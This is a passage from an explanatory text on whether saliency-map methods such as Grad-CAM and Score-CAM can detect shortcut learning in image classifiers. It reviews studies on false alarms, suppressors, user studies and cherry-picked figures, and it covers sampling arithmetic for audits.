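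A second limitation is that Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of every map and didn't separate importance for "cat" from importance for "dog". The watermark counted in favour of "dog" in the confounded networks, but probably in favour of "cat", on average, in the clean ones. The clean networks had a lower AUC on confounded photographs than on balanced ones, whereas putting a watermark that favoured "dog" mostly on dogs should have raised it. Maps that kept their plus and minus signs might therefore have distinguished the two groups of networks.

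The experiments also tested only small convolutional networks of one general design, ran each saliency method at its default settings, and didn't include any CAM methods. Clark and colleagues' results are a strong reason to doubt that a highlighted watermark shows the model learned a shortcut, but they don't undermine the horse case, which also rests on evidence from cutting out the tag and adding it elsewhere.

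### Suppressors: cues a model should use even though they don't predict the label

Even a perfectly faithful map can lead an auditor to see a shortcut where there is none. Suppose pneumonia makes a patch of lung 10 units brighter on an X-ray. The exposure also varies from patient to patient and brightens the whole image by a random amount. Two patients might have these values:

| Patient | Exposure | Lung patch | Empty corner | Lung minus corner |
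|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 20 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| No pneumonia | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The lung patch is equally bright in both patients, so it can't separate them. The corner can't predict pneumonia on its own either, because exposure has nothing to do with the disease. But subtracting the corner's brightness from the lung patch's gives the right answer every time, which makes the corner a suppressor.

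The best linear model here has a weight of 1 for the lung patch and −1 for the corner. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) reports a proof that, for linear models, the importance scores from gradient-based methods and LRP reduce to the model's weights. These methods would therefore give the lung patch and the corner scores of equal size and opposite sign. An auditor who saw the corner highlighted might conclude that the model uses it as a shortcut.

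Editing the image wouldn't correct this mistake. If someone painted the pneumonia patient's corner black (a value of 0), the output would rise from 10 to 30. The model relies on the corner, so a faithful map should highlight it. But removing the corner from the training images would make the model worse. Clark and colleagues warn against trying to correct a model that uses a watermark in this way.

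To tell a suppressor from a shortcut, the auditor also has to check whether the cue predicts the label by itself. In the invented hospital group, tags are far more common on positive X-rays, so the tag can't be a pure suppressor. By contrast, the corner in the example above would be about equally bright in patients with and without pneumonia.

Suppression probably doesn't explain Clark and colleagues' main result. Only the balanced networks could have learned to use the watermark purely as a suppressor, so the watermark should have had more importance in their maps than in the clean networks' maps, but it had less with every method.

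Score-CAM might make the opposite mistake. The linear model outputs 30 when one channel's mask shows only the pneumonia patient's lung patch and everything else is black, and −20 when another channel's mask shows only the corner. After a softmax over channels, almost all the weight goes to the lung channel, so the map would leave the corner nearly blank even though the model depends on it.

### Similar tests of Grad-CAM

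Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, compared saliency maps, including Grad-CAM's, across models trained for different tasks. They pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into pictures of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They then trained two networks on the same 100,000 pictures, one to name the object and the other to name the scene. Removing the object reduced the first network's accuracy to that of random guessing but didn't reduce the second's. Of the saliency methods, Grad-CAM showed the biggest difference between the two networks in the importance assigned to the object.

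Their next experiment comes closer to testing a shortcut. They trained ten networks to name ten kinds of scene. The first network's training pictures had a dog in every scene of one kind, bamboo forests, the second's had a dog in two kinds, including bamboo forests, and so on up to all ten. Removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 percentage points for networks trained with dogs in six or fewer kinds of scene, but by at most 2 points for the rest. The importance that Grad-CAM gave the dog closely followed this pattern, while the importance given by the other saliency methods changed much less.

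Yang and Kim also looked for false alarms. They altered the pixels of a pasted dog until it had almost no effect on the network's output, though a person could still see it clearly. Most methods gave that region much more importance than before in over 80% of the pictures. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient were the exceptions. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) later made false alarms one of its standard measures.

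Grad-CAM's good results may come partly from the type of network. Yang and Kim used ResNet-50, for which Grad-CAM's last-layer map divides the logit correctly among its cells, which Score-CAM's map isn't guaranteed to do.

Grad-CAM did worse in Zhou and colleagues' experiments with altered bird photographs, although they also used a ResNet. The networks could become more accurate only by relying more on the altered region, so Zhou and colleagues made maps at several points during training and checked whether the altered region's share of the map rose with accuracy. The share rose consistently only when SHAP was used on photographs with watermarks. For other combinations of method and alteration, the trend was weak or noisy.

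In another experiment, they trained 120 networks and gradually made the birds themselves informative again, so that the networks could rely less on the alteration. The share of SHAP's map that fell on the watermark decreased, as it should, and the plain gradient partly showed the same trend. The other alterations showed no such trend, even with SHAP. Grad-CAM may therefore track reliance on a large pasted dog but not on a blur or a shift in hue.

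Two smaller examples support different answers. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) compares two networks, one trained with a marker in one corner of the image and one trained without it. For the first network, the highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the marker in 100% of marked images. It fell on the same corner in 92% of unmarked images, possibly because the network used that corner to detect whether the marker was present. For the second network, the highest point rarely fell on that corner.

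In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by a coloured patch and often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. The Grad-CAM map for one of these mistakes mainly highlighted the sheep, so it did not reveal the missing patch. The textbook's figures come from one network of each kind, and the sheep example is a single picture.

*ViG-Bias* (2024) measured how much Grad-CAM's highlights overlapped with faces in a hair-colour task. The overlap was significantly higher for pictures that went against the bias in the data. This supports the idea that the highlights follow the bias, but the two groups contain different pictures, and their highlights can also differ for reasons unrelated to bias. Clark and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same pictures for all their networks.

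### Information that people can't see

Saliency maps can contain information about what a model has learned even when the highlighted region doesn't reveal it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) describes classifiers trained to tell from a map whether a model relied on a planted shortcut. They did better than chance with every saliency method in the study, even on images that didn't contain the shortcut and came from unrelated classes. In some of these maps, a person would have seen no obvious sign that the model relied on the shortcut.

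This suggests that Clark and colleagues' measure, which reduces the watermark's region to one average, misses some of what the maps contain. But this doesn't justify the usual practice of looking for a red patch, because the classifiers needed prior knowledge of maps from models with and without the shortcut, which an auditor with a single model doesn't have.

### What this means for Score-CAM

None of the experiments by Clark and colleagues, Yang and Kim, or Zhou and colleagues included Score-CAM, so they don't show how often it falsely flags watermarks. There is reason to expect some false alarms, because a channel that responds to lettering or sharp edges will be active over a watermark even if the later layers don't use that signal, and a softmax over channels would still give the channel a positive weight.

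Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before an audit, in which developers train models that must use a known cue and check that the saliency method highlights it. Clark and colleagues' results show why the dry run should also include models trained without the cue. If Score-CAM highlights a metal tag just as strongly for networks trained on images without tags, a red patch over the tag in the hospital network's saliency map is no evidence that the network learned the shortcut.

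## Can an auditor find an unknown shortcut by looking at maps?

A dry run can only test a cue that someone already suspects. Auditors often hope that maps will also reveal unsuspected cues, because in the horse case the map pointed to a tag that nobody had thought about. Julius Adebayo, first author on the study of randomisation checks, tested this with three co-authors in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They imagine an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital's tag, and she has only the explanations to help her find out.

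### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo and colleagues used hand X-rays from five age groups, knee X-rays in five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each experiment, they added one cue to the training images of a single class: the hospital tag "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. For example, they put the tag on hand X-rays from the pre-puberty group.

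They also checked, without using maps, whether each network had learned the shortcut. They took images that lacked the cue and that the network put in some other class, and added the cue to them. They call the fraction that the network then moved to the class the cue was planted in the spurious score. Suppose an auditor has 400 untagged X-rays that the invented hospital group's network labels "no pneumonia". The auditor pastes a tag onto each one, and the network relabels 360 of them "pneumonia". The spurious score is 360/400, or 0.90.

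Networks that scored above 0.85 counted as spurious models, and those that scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class counted as normal. These cut-offs leave little doubt about which networks relied on the cue. The normal networks' low scores also show that pasting in a tag isn't enough to push images into that class. However, the experiments leave out networks with scores in between, which may be common in practice and probably have maps that are harder to tell apart. The score also misses changes that don't flip the network's answer. If a tag raised the pneumonia score from 0.10 to 0.45 on every X-ray, the spurious score would be 0.

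### Two networks and two kinds of image

The maps came from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, which all use pixel-level gradients. None of the four is a CAM method, so the results may not apply to Score-CAM.

Each measure is the similarity (SSIM) between two maps of the same image:

| Measure | One map | The other map |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Spurious model, image with the cue | Correct map, with all its value on the cue |
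| Cause for concern | Spurious model, image without the cue | Normal model, image without the cue |
| False alarm | Normal model, image with the cue | Spurious model, image with the cue |
| False alarm against the correct map | Normal model, image with the cue | The spurious model's correct map |

A good method should score high on the known-signal measure and low on the other three. The cause-for-concern measure covers the case where an auditor has only ordinary images. If both networks' maps look the same on those images, the auditor can't use the maps to detect a shortcut.

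Adebayo and colleagues treat an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high. For the hand X-rays, the averages were:

| Cue and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
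| Tag: false alarm against the correct map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur: known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur: cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur: false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The maps highlighted a visible tag that the network relied on. The known-signal scores for the tag were lower on the knee X-rays (0.47 to 0.76) and higher on the dogs (0.71 to 0.88). For the blur, no method scored above 0.35 on any of the three datasets, which is consistent with the difficulties Zhou and colleagues had with cues of this kind. However, the paper's appendix lists an undefined measure that looks like the known-signal measure under a different name. On that measure, the blurred hand X-rays score between 0.49 and 0.92. If the two measures are the same, the paper's results for blur contradict each other.

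False alarms were common. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient's maps had a similarity to the correct map of 0.76 for networks that ignored the tag and 0.71 for networks that relied on it. An auditor would have been slightly more suspicious of the networks that ignored the tag, as with Clark and colleagues' watermarks.

Comparing the false-alarm and cause-for-concern scores reveals a related problem. In 11 of the 12 combinations of method and dataset, the maps of a normal network and a spurious one were more alike on tagged images than on untagged ones. They should have differed most on tagged images, since only the spurious network uses the tag. Every method may have highlighted the tag because of its sharp edges, whatever the network had learned.

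The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown tag. But three of the four methods scored 0.32 to 0.42 across the datasets, which on their scale means the two networks' maps were only weakly similar. The shortcut may not explain this difference, because gradient maps are noisy and two normal networks with different random seeds might differ just as much. The paper doesn't report that comparison. An auditor with a single network also has no second map to compare with.

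*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, by Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, raises a more basic objection to these measures. The researchers drew artificial heat maps for simple pictures of hearts and ovals with a planted stripe. In the ideal version, the spurious model's map highlighted the stripe and the normal model's map highlighted the shape. The two maps highlighted entirely different places on images with the stripe, yet their false-alarm similarity was 0.990. Maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, close to the ideal maps' 1.000. The SSIM values therefore can't be read as the chance that a person would notice the shortcut.

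Anyone repeating the experiment with Score-CAM would need a measure other than SSIM. A map with 7 by 7 cells can't match the exact outline of a small tag, so it would score low even if it highlighted the right cell.

### If no inspected image has the tag

Suppose the invented hospital group sends its network to a hospital that doesn't use metal tags, and an auditor there looks at 50 Score-CAM maps. None of the maps can highlight a tag, because the images don't contain one. All 50 might highlight the lungs, and the auditor would probably approve the network, even though it misses many cases of pneumonia when there is no tag.

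An auditor who used the group's own X-rays would soon come across a tag, since 42.5% of them have one. But the auditor would also need a map for the right class. The tag counts towards "pneumonia", so a map for "no pneumonia" may not highlight it. Adebayo and colleagues advise making maps of images that contain the suspected cue, for the class it goes with. This is sensible for confirming a suspicion but isn't much help to an auditor who has none. An auditor who already suspects the tag could paste it onto other X-rays and measure the spurious score without any map.

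When a cue always appears in the same position, a map can sometimes highlight that position even in images without the cue. In the marker example from *Introduction to Computer Vision*, the plain gradient's highest point fell on the empty corner in 56% of unmarked images, compared with 92% for Grad-CAM. An auditor who saw the empty corner highlighted so often would have good reason to investigate. Accuracy on unmarked images was a simpler warning, however. The network with the shortcut got 63.0% of them right, compared with 86.5% for the network trained without the marker.

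Adebayo and colleagues also tested two alternatives to saliency maps. One was TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept the user chooses, such as hospital tags. The user collects images that show the concept and trains a simple classifier to recognise the pattern they produce inside the network. TCAV then measures how the class score changes when the network's internal values move towards that pattern. When the researchers tested for each shortcut, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores didn't show that the network was using something else.

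A program could propose the concepts by cutting images into segments, but in the trial this isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

The other alternative ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. If an X-ray has a tag and its most influential training images all have tags too, the auditor may notice the pattern. Adebayo and colleagues argue that the auditor again has to start with a tagged X-ray. They also found that a common quality check, the fraction of influential images that belong to the test image's true class, was higher in networks that relied on the shortcut, so an auditor who used it would have trusted those networks more.

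Their point about needing a tagged image may be too strict. In the sheep example from *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, where Grad-CAM didn't reveal the missing patch, the researchers also mapped which pixels had mattered in the most influential training image, and that map highlighted the patch. This is only one image, but it shows that a cue missing from the test image may still be visible in the training data.

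### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge networks that classified dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each network for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one group that the network might rely on a spurious signal and told the other nothing. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores or influential training images; in a control condition, they saw only the network's predictions.

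The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led the uninformed group to clearly reject the spurious models. In the informed group, only people who saw TCAV scores rejected them.

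The maps did have some effect, though. Uninformed people who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the spurious models a median rating of 3, compared with 4 from those who saw only predictions, and the paper marks the SmoothGrad result as statistically significant. The SmoothGrad group still gave normal models a median of 4, so the maps hadn't made them suspicious of everything. Whether this counts as detection depends on what the auditor has to do. A rating of 3 might prompt a second look, but it wouldn't necessarily stop a hospital from using the network. The ratings also don't show whether the people who hesitated had noticed the planted cue or just found the maps odd.

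### A classifier that reads the maps

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* replies directly to Adebayo and colleagues, claiming in its full title that some explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It replaces the human auditor with a trained classifier. The researchers took two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, and planted a small square, a vertical stripe or noise over the whole image. For each cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind, then had to sort the other 60, using new images.

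The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy, so guessing gives 0.5. The saliency maps came from Integrated Gradients, and the scores were:

| Cue | dSprites, all images | dSprites, other classes without the cue | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, other classes without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

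"Other classes" are those whose training images never had the cue. If the cue appeared with circles, for example, these columns would cover pictures of squares without the cue. A map showing only what the network relied on for such a picture would contain no trace of the shortcut, and the researchers' artificial ideal maps did score about 0.5 here. The real maps scored higher, and their scores on 3dshapes were almost perfect.

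The classifier must therefore have used something other than a highlight on the cue. Training on altered images may leave traces all over a network's maps, such as a slightly different texture. If so, the classifier may have detected which networks were trained on images with the cue, whether or not they relied on it. The experiment compared networks trained on data with the planted cue to networks trained on clean data, so it can't separate reliance on the cue from exposure to it. A comparison group like Clark and colleagues' balanced networks, which were trained with the watermark equally often in both classes, would have helped.

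The classifier's training was also very specific. It used 140 networks with known answers, all trained on the same task and with the same cue as the networks it was tested on. The cue was unknown only in that some of the images didn't show it. An auditor who built such a collection would have to choose a cue to plant, and so would already need to know the shortcut, unless a classifier trained on some cues could recognise others.

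The two studies are compatible. Adebayo and colleagues found little evidence that people can spot an unknown shortcut by looking at a few maps, while Cardozo and colleagues found that the maps can contain information that people don't see. Neither study tested Score-CAM, whose coarse maps might not preserve such faint information.

### Why a review of user studies is more positive

The psychologist Romy Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 experiments and interview studies in which people used saliency maps. Grad-CAM, the most common method, appeared in 57% of the studies. Of the 47 studies that compared giving people maps with giving them no explanation, just over half found a benefit in at least one condition, 70% found no effect in at least one, and 30% found that the maps did harm. The evidence for benefits was most consistent when the task was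 to find bugs or biases in a model.

Müller counts Adebayo and colleagues' experiment among the studies that found a benefit, but notes that the benefit appeared only under some conditions. Her standard is whether people did better with maps than without them, and the drop in the median rating from 4 to 3 meets it. The same ratings fell short of what Adebayo and colleagues wanted, which was for people to reject the faulty network.

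Many of the successes also come from easier situations than the engineer's. In an early experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and people trusted it less after seeing which parts of the images it used. The snow was plainly visible and obviously a bad reason to call an animal a wolf. Two later studies in the review found that maps helped people predict a biased network's mistakes, but the images in those studies contained the bias. These results support using maps to recognise a visible shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues' results for the tag on the known-signal measure were roughly the same.

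The choice of method can also matter. Müller describes an experiment by Achtibat and colleagues (2023) in which people judged whether a network had relied on an artefact in the data. Grad-CAM helped them, but with Integrated Gradients they did no better than chance. The maps were also more useful for recognising when a network had used the artefact than when it hadn't. This is a problem for audits, where people often want to use a map to show that a model doesn't rely on an artefact.

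Müller's review doesn't weigh the studies by quality, and only 53% of them reported a statistical analysis. She lists several risks, including that experts may stop looking after finding one apparent problem. In one experiment, people couldn't always tell from the maps whether a network had used the object in a photograph or the caption printed on it, even though both were visible.

Maps may also draw people's attention to the wrong kind of cue. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in a new photograph. Everyone first saw 12 similar photographs with the network's answers, and half also saw LRP maps of those photographs. People with maps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people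 without them. Across both groups, fewer than half of the predictions were right for photographs that the network got wrong, the cases an auditor most needs to anticipate.

Alqaraawi and colleagues also asked participants which features the network seemed to respond to. With maps, 84% of the features people named were things a map can outline, such as legs or ears. Without maps, 55% were, and people more often mentioned general properties such as colour and background. The researchers are unsure whether the maps drew people away from those properties or just added more body parts to their lists. If the maps did draw people away, an auditor with maps could be less likely to think of a blur or a difference in brightness than one without them.

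Some recent user studies measure something other than whether people can find shortcuts. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision viewed gradient maps from networks trained in three ways. They rated whether each map was sufficient to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. Maps from a network with a hidden shortcut could score well on both ratings, and Müller found that maps often raise trust without improving people's performance.

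*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) did ask people to find spurious features, in models that explain their answers through concepts or typical image patches. But the instructions first explained shortcut learning with the wolf and snow example, so the participants resembled Adebayo and colleagues' informed group more than unsuspecting auditors.

Software can take over part of the search. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups for Auditing Vision Model* (2026) presents a method for auditing trained models whose shortcuts are unknown and may vary from image to image. The method groups maps with similar spatial patterns, then intervenes on those regions inside the model to see whether its performance changes. An auditor would no longer have to notice by eye that many maps highlight the upper left corner, for example. The method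 is better suited to finding a tag in a fixed place than a blur, and it can find a tag only if some images contain one or the model responds visibly to its absence.

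## How much can a few chosen examples prove?

Readers of a paper or audit report usually see far fewer heat maps than its authors did. An auditor might compute 2,000 maps and print eight. How much those eight prove depends on how the auditor picked them and on settings that can change a map without changing the model.

### The choices behind a figure

Anyone who prepares a figure of heat maps makes at least six choices:

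- Image: a network's maps may lie on the lungs for most X-rays and on a corner for a few.
- Method: Grad-CAM and Score-CAM can highlight different regions of the same X-ray.
- Layer: an early layer may trace the outline of a metal tag that the last one blurs into its surroundings.
- Class: Wang and colleagues show a photograph of a dog and a cat to which VGG-16 gave a probability of 49.6% for "bull mastiff" and 0.2% for "tiger cat". The map for "tiger cat" highlights the cat. Printed alone, it could suggest that the network had recognised a cat.
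- Colour scale: software usually stretches each map over the full range of colours. Suppose retraining leaves the value over a tag at 3 but raises the highest value over the lungs from 3 to 9. The tag fades from the top of the scale to a third of the way up, although its own value hasn't changed.
- Threshold: in the earlier example with three channels, the tag's cell reached 14% of the map's highest value with logits and 32% with probabilities. A figure that shows only values above 30% of the highest would include the tag in the second map and not in the first.

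Some figures set the threshold as a share of the image instead. Müller illustrates three saliency methods on a photograph of a lighthouse by showing the 5% of the image that each method ranks highest. This format always highlights 5% of the image, even if the map is almost uniform.

These choices multiply. Three methods, two layers, two classes and two colour scales give 24 versions of the map for a single image.

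Somani and Prasad (2025), in *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, applied nine saliency methods, including Score-CAM, to the same ResNet-50 to measure how much the choice of method matters. They compared maps by intersection over union (IoU), the area both maps highlight divided by the area at least one highlights. On a standard set of everyday photographs, the IoU of Grad-CAM and LIME was often below 0.4, and they report similarly low overlap for other methods, including Score-CAM.

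If two maps highlight areas of equal size, an IoU of 0.4 means that 57% of each area lies inside the other. That is well above chance, since two random selections of a fifth of the image would have an IoU of about 0.11. But the maps still differ enough that an author who wants to show a highlighted red background may well find a method that highlights it.

Somani and Prasad wanted maps that cover whole objects, so their study doesn't show which method was most faithful. They suggest that a region is probably meaningful if several methods highlight it. But agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because methods can share an error. For example, all five methods that Clark and colleagues tested gave the watermark extra importance in networks trained on images without watermarks.

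The same paper shows how impressions from individual pictures can conflict. It describes Score-CAM in one passage as a method that may highlight a bird's beak or belly and miss the rest of the body, and in another as one that captures more area than other methods but often spills into the background. Both descriptions may be true of different images. Score-CAM's average IoU with the objects' outlines, between 0.52 and 0.65 on three datasets, is consistent with either description.

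### What eight pictures can rule out

Suppose 5% of a network's maps have some fault, such as high values over a metal tag. Even if an auditor picks eight images at random for a figure, the chance that none of their maps has the fault is 0.95⁸, or about 0.66. The auditor would need 59 random images for a 95% chance of seeing at least one faulty map.

An author who chooses the images has no such difficulty. Among 2,000 test images, about 100 have faulty maps, enough to fill twelve figures of eight. Another author could fill more than 200 figures with clean maps from the same network. Even a very rare fault can fill one figure:

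| Share of maps with the fault | Chance that eight random maps show none | Random maps needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Faulty maps among 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 14 | 400 |
| 5% | 66% | 59 | 100 |
| 1% | 92% | 299 | 20 |
| 0.5% | 96% | 598 | 10 |

In practice, the auditor doesn't know how common the fault is and has to work backwards from the sample. If none of n random images shows the fault, the auditor can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from finding the rate p at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

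(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. The upper limit on the rate is about 5% with 60 clean maps and about 1% with 300. The approximation is rough for very small samples. With eight clean maps, the rule gives 38% and the exact answer is 31%, so the fault could still affect nearly a third of the images.

Eight randomly selected maps provide stronger evidence when the fault is common. If all eight show it, the auditor can be 95% confident that the fault rate is above 69%. Eight chosen maps could look the same but wouldn't support any such estimate, so readers need to know how the author picked the images to judge a figure.

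The arithmetic applies only to the collection that the sample came from. The auditor who looked at 50 maps from a hospital without metal tags learned nothing about X-rays with tags, however random the sample was. The calculation also assumes that people recognise every faulty map. If they notice only 80% of them, a fault rate of 5% looks like 4%, and the auditor needs 74 images instead of 59 for the same chance of noticing at least one.

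A single genuine example proves that a map highlighting the tag can occur with this model, image and settings. That is enough to refute a claim that the model's maps never highlight the tag. It doesn't show how often they do, or that another model's maps do so less often.

Comparisons between networks are especially easy to distort. Suppose two networks each have faulty maps for 5% of images, and the faults are independent. Among 2,000 images, the first network's map would be faulty and the second's clean for about 95. An author could print eight of these pairs as proof that the second network is better, even though about 95 other pairs would favor the first. Even in an honestly chosen pair, the maps may differ only because training is random.

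### The debugging pictures in the Score-CAM paper

Wang and colleagues end their paper with examples of how Score-CAM might help people diagnose problems with a model. One example compares maps from two versions of VGG-16, one with an accuracy of 22.0% and one that had been fine-tuned, meaning trained further for the task at hand, to an accuracy of 90.1%. The fine-tuned version's map is more focused, which they take to show that noise in the map indicates how well the network classifies. They also suggest that training may be complete once the map stops changing.

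The two maps show only that one was more focused than the other. Fine-tuning could produce this difference without making the network use better regions, because it usually makes a network more confident, and larger differences between scores can by themselves concentrate a Score-CAM map on fewer channels.

To test the claim, researchers could save a network at 20 points during training and make maps of several hundred random images at each point. They would need to define focus beforehand, for example as the share of the map in its five highest cells, and check whether it rises with accuracy. They should also include an accurate network that relies on a shortcut, because a map entirely on a metal tag is also very focused. Zhou and colleagues did a related check of Grad-CAM maps during training and found only a weak or noisy trend. The suggestion about when training is complete needs a separate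 test, comparing when the maps stop changing with when accuracy on new images stops rising.

The other example is a photograph labeled "bicycle" that the network classified as "person". Wang and colleagues made a map for each class and concluded from the difference that people appear in most of the training set's bicycle pictures, that the network therefore associates people with bicycles, and that the region with the person caused the mistake.

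The maps can't show how many training pictures contain people, but someone could count them. The explanation is also doubtful, because if most pictures labelled "bicycle" contained a person, the network could learn to treat a person as evidence for "bicycle", which would make this mistake less likely. A simpler explanation is that the photograph contained both a person and a bicycle, and the network had to pick one.

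The claim about the person's region is easier to test. Researchers could erase the person, see whether the answer changes to "bicycle", and compare this with the effect of erasing an equally large region elsewhere. To see whether the problem is general, they could compare the network's error rates on all bicycle pictures with and without people. Error rates of 20% with people and 4% without would support the explanation much better than 12% in both groups.

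### How researchers and practitioners use examples

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed how researchers had used saliency maps to explain reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn how to act from rewards. The survey covered four types of map, none of them a CAM method. In 90 papers, they found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that relied on saliency maps. These claims came from 11 of the papers, and all were about Atari video games.

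All 46 claims treated the highlighted areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three came with further evidence. One was backed by more saliency maps from other runs of the game, and the other two by tests that changed what the agent saw.

Atrey and colleagues then tested some explanations themselves. In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. According to a well-known explanation, the trained agent learns to open a tunnel through the wall and aim at it, and a saliency map that highlights the tunnel seems to confirm this. If the explanation were right, the map should highlight the tunnel wherever it is. But the tunnel's importance fell when they moved the bricks to one side and rose when they moved them to the other. Mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle together didn't preserve the pattern either.

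In another game, *Amidar*, the researchers had the impression from the maps for a few memorable frames that enemies were highlighted more when they came close to the player. When they measured this over 1,000 frames, the correlation was weak for all five enemies, although two showed a slight tendency in the expected direction. That tendency disappeared when the researchers deliberately moved the enemies.

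The survey is from 2019 and covers only game-playing agents, so its figures don't describe how people use Score-CAM on image classifiers today.

In the position paper *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) explain why such mistakes are easy to make. People who inspect pictures may cherry-pick them without intending to. The pictures can also work like the inkblots in a Rorschach test and reinforce what the researcher already believes. They add that proving something exists is usually weak evidence that it matters to the network.

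They mainly recommend making claims that a result could prove wrong. For example, an experiment could disprove the claim that "adding a tag raises the pneumonia score on most untagged X-rays, and by more than adding a random patch does", but "the network pays attention to the tag" is too vague to disprove.

There is less evidence about what practitioners do with a handful of maps. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (2022), Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues asked 18 people with machine-learning experience to find faults in a network that classified birds. The researchers had planted several faults. For example, every training picture of a Gila woodpecker contained a cactus, but some of the test pictures didn't. Participants could look at SmoothGrad maps of single images and at written summaries of the features the network used across many images.

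One participant decided from a few images that the network relied too much on colour, looked at some other species to confirm the idea, and then didn't search for other faults. Several others formed a wrong hypothesis from very few images, didn't check it further, and proposed fixes that wouldn't have helped. Müller's warning about experts who stop looking comes from this study, but Balayn and colleagues report that behaviour in only the first participant.

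A more common problem was that participants concentrated on images the network had visibly misclassified and often forgot that it could also get a species right for a bad reason. An auditor who looks only at maps of misclassified X-rays could make the same error, since relying on a tag that is common on positive images produces many correct answers.

### Making a sample of maps count

The simplest remedy is to choose the images at random. Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda (2023), in *A matter of attitude*, point out that none of four earlier papers on saliency maps explains how its examples were selected. For their own gradient maps, they drew correctly classified test images at random, printed two examples in the main text and put the rest in an appendix. An audit should also sample misclassified images, because their maps may look different.

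Publishing the random seed lets readers repeat the draw, but the author has to fix the seed before seeing any maps. If a fifth of the maps are faulty, a random set of eight has a 17% chance of containing no faulty maps, but an author who tries ten seeds has an 84% chance of finding at least one such set. A colleague who has not seen the maps could supply the seed instead.

A random sample can contain too few of the images that matter. If only 2% of X-rays had a tag, a sample of 60 would probably include only one or two. The auditor could instead draw 60 images with tags and 60 without, and report the two groups separately. All 120 maps can go in an appendix, even if the main text has room for only eight.

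People's expectations can also influence how they read the maps. An auditor who knows which network has been retrained to ignore tags may dismiss a faint patch over the tag as noise in that network's map but see it as a fault in the other's. Blinded rating prevents this. A colleague makes maps of the same 60 tagged X-rays for both networks, removes the network names and shuffles all 120 maps. Two raters separately answer the same written question about each map, such as whether its highest value falls on the tag. If they often disagree, the question is too vague or the maps are too unclear.

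Blinding works less well for comparing saliency methods, because LIME's blocks are easy to tell from Grad-CAM's smooth patches. Blinding also can't rule out false alarms.

Before making the maps, the auditor should also write down the software, layer, class, colour scale and threshold, and what will count as highlighting the tag. Otherwise, someone could try all 24 versions of each map and report the most striking one. A numerical measure also lets the auditor cover more than a sample. *Shared Interest* (2022), for example, offers measures for sorting and ranking all the images in a dataset.

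### When to choose examples deliberately

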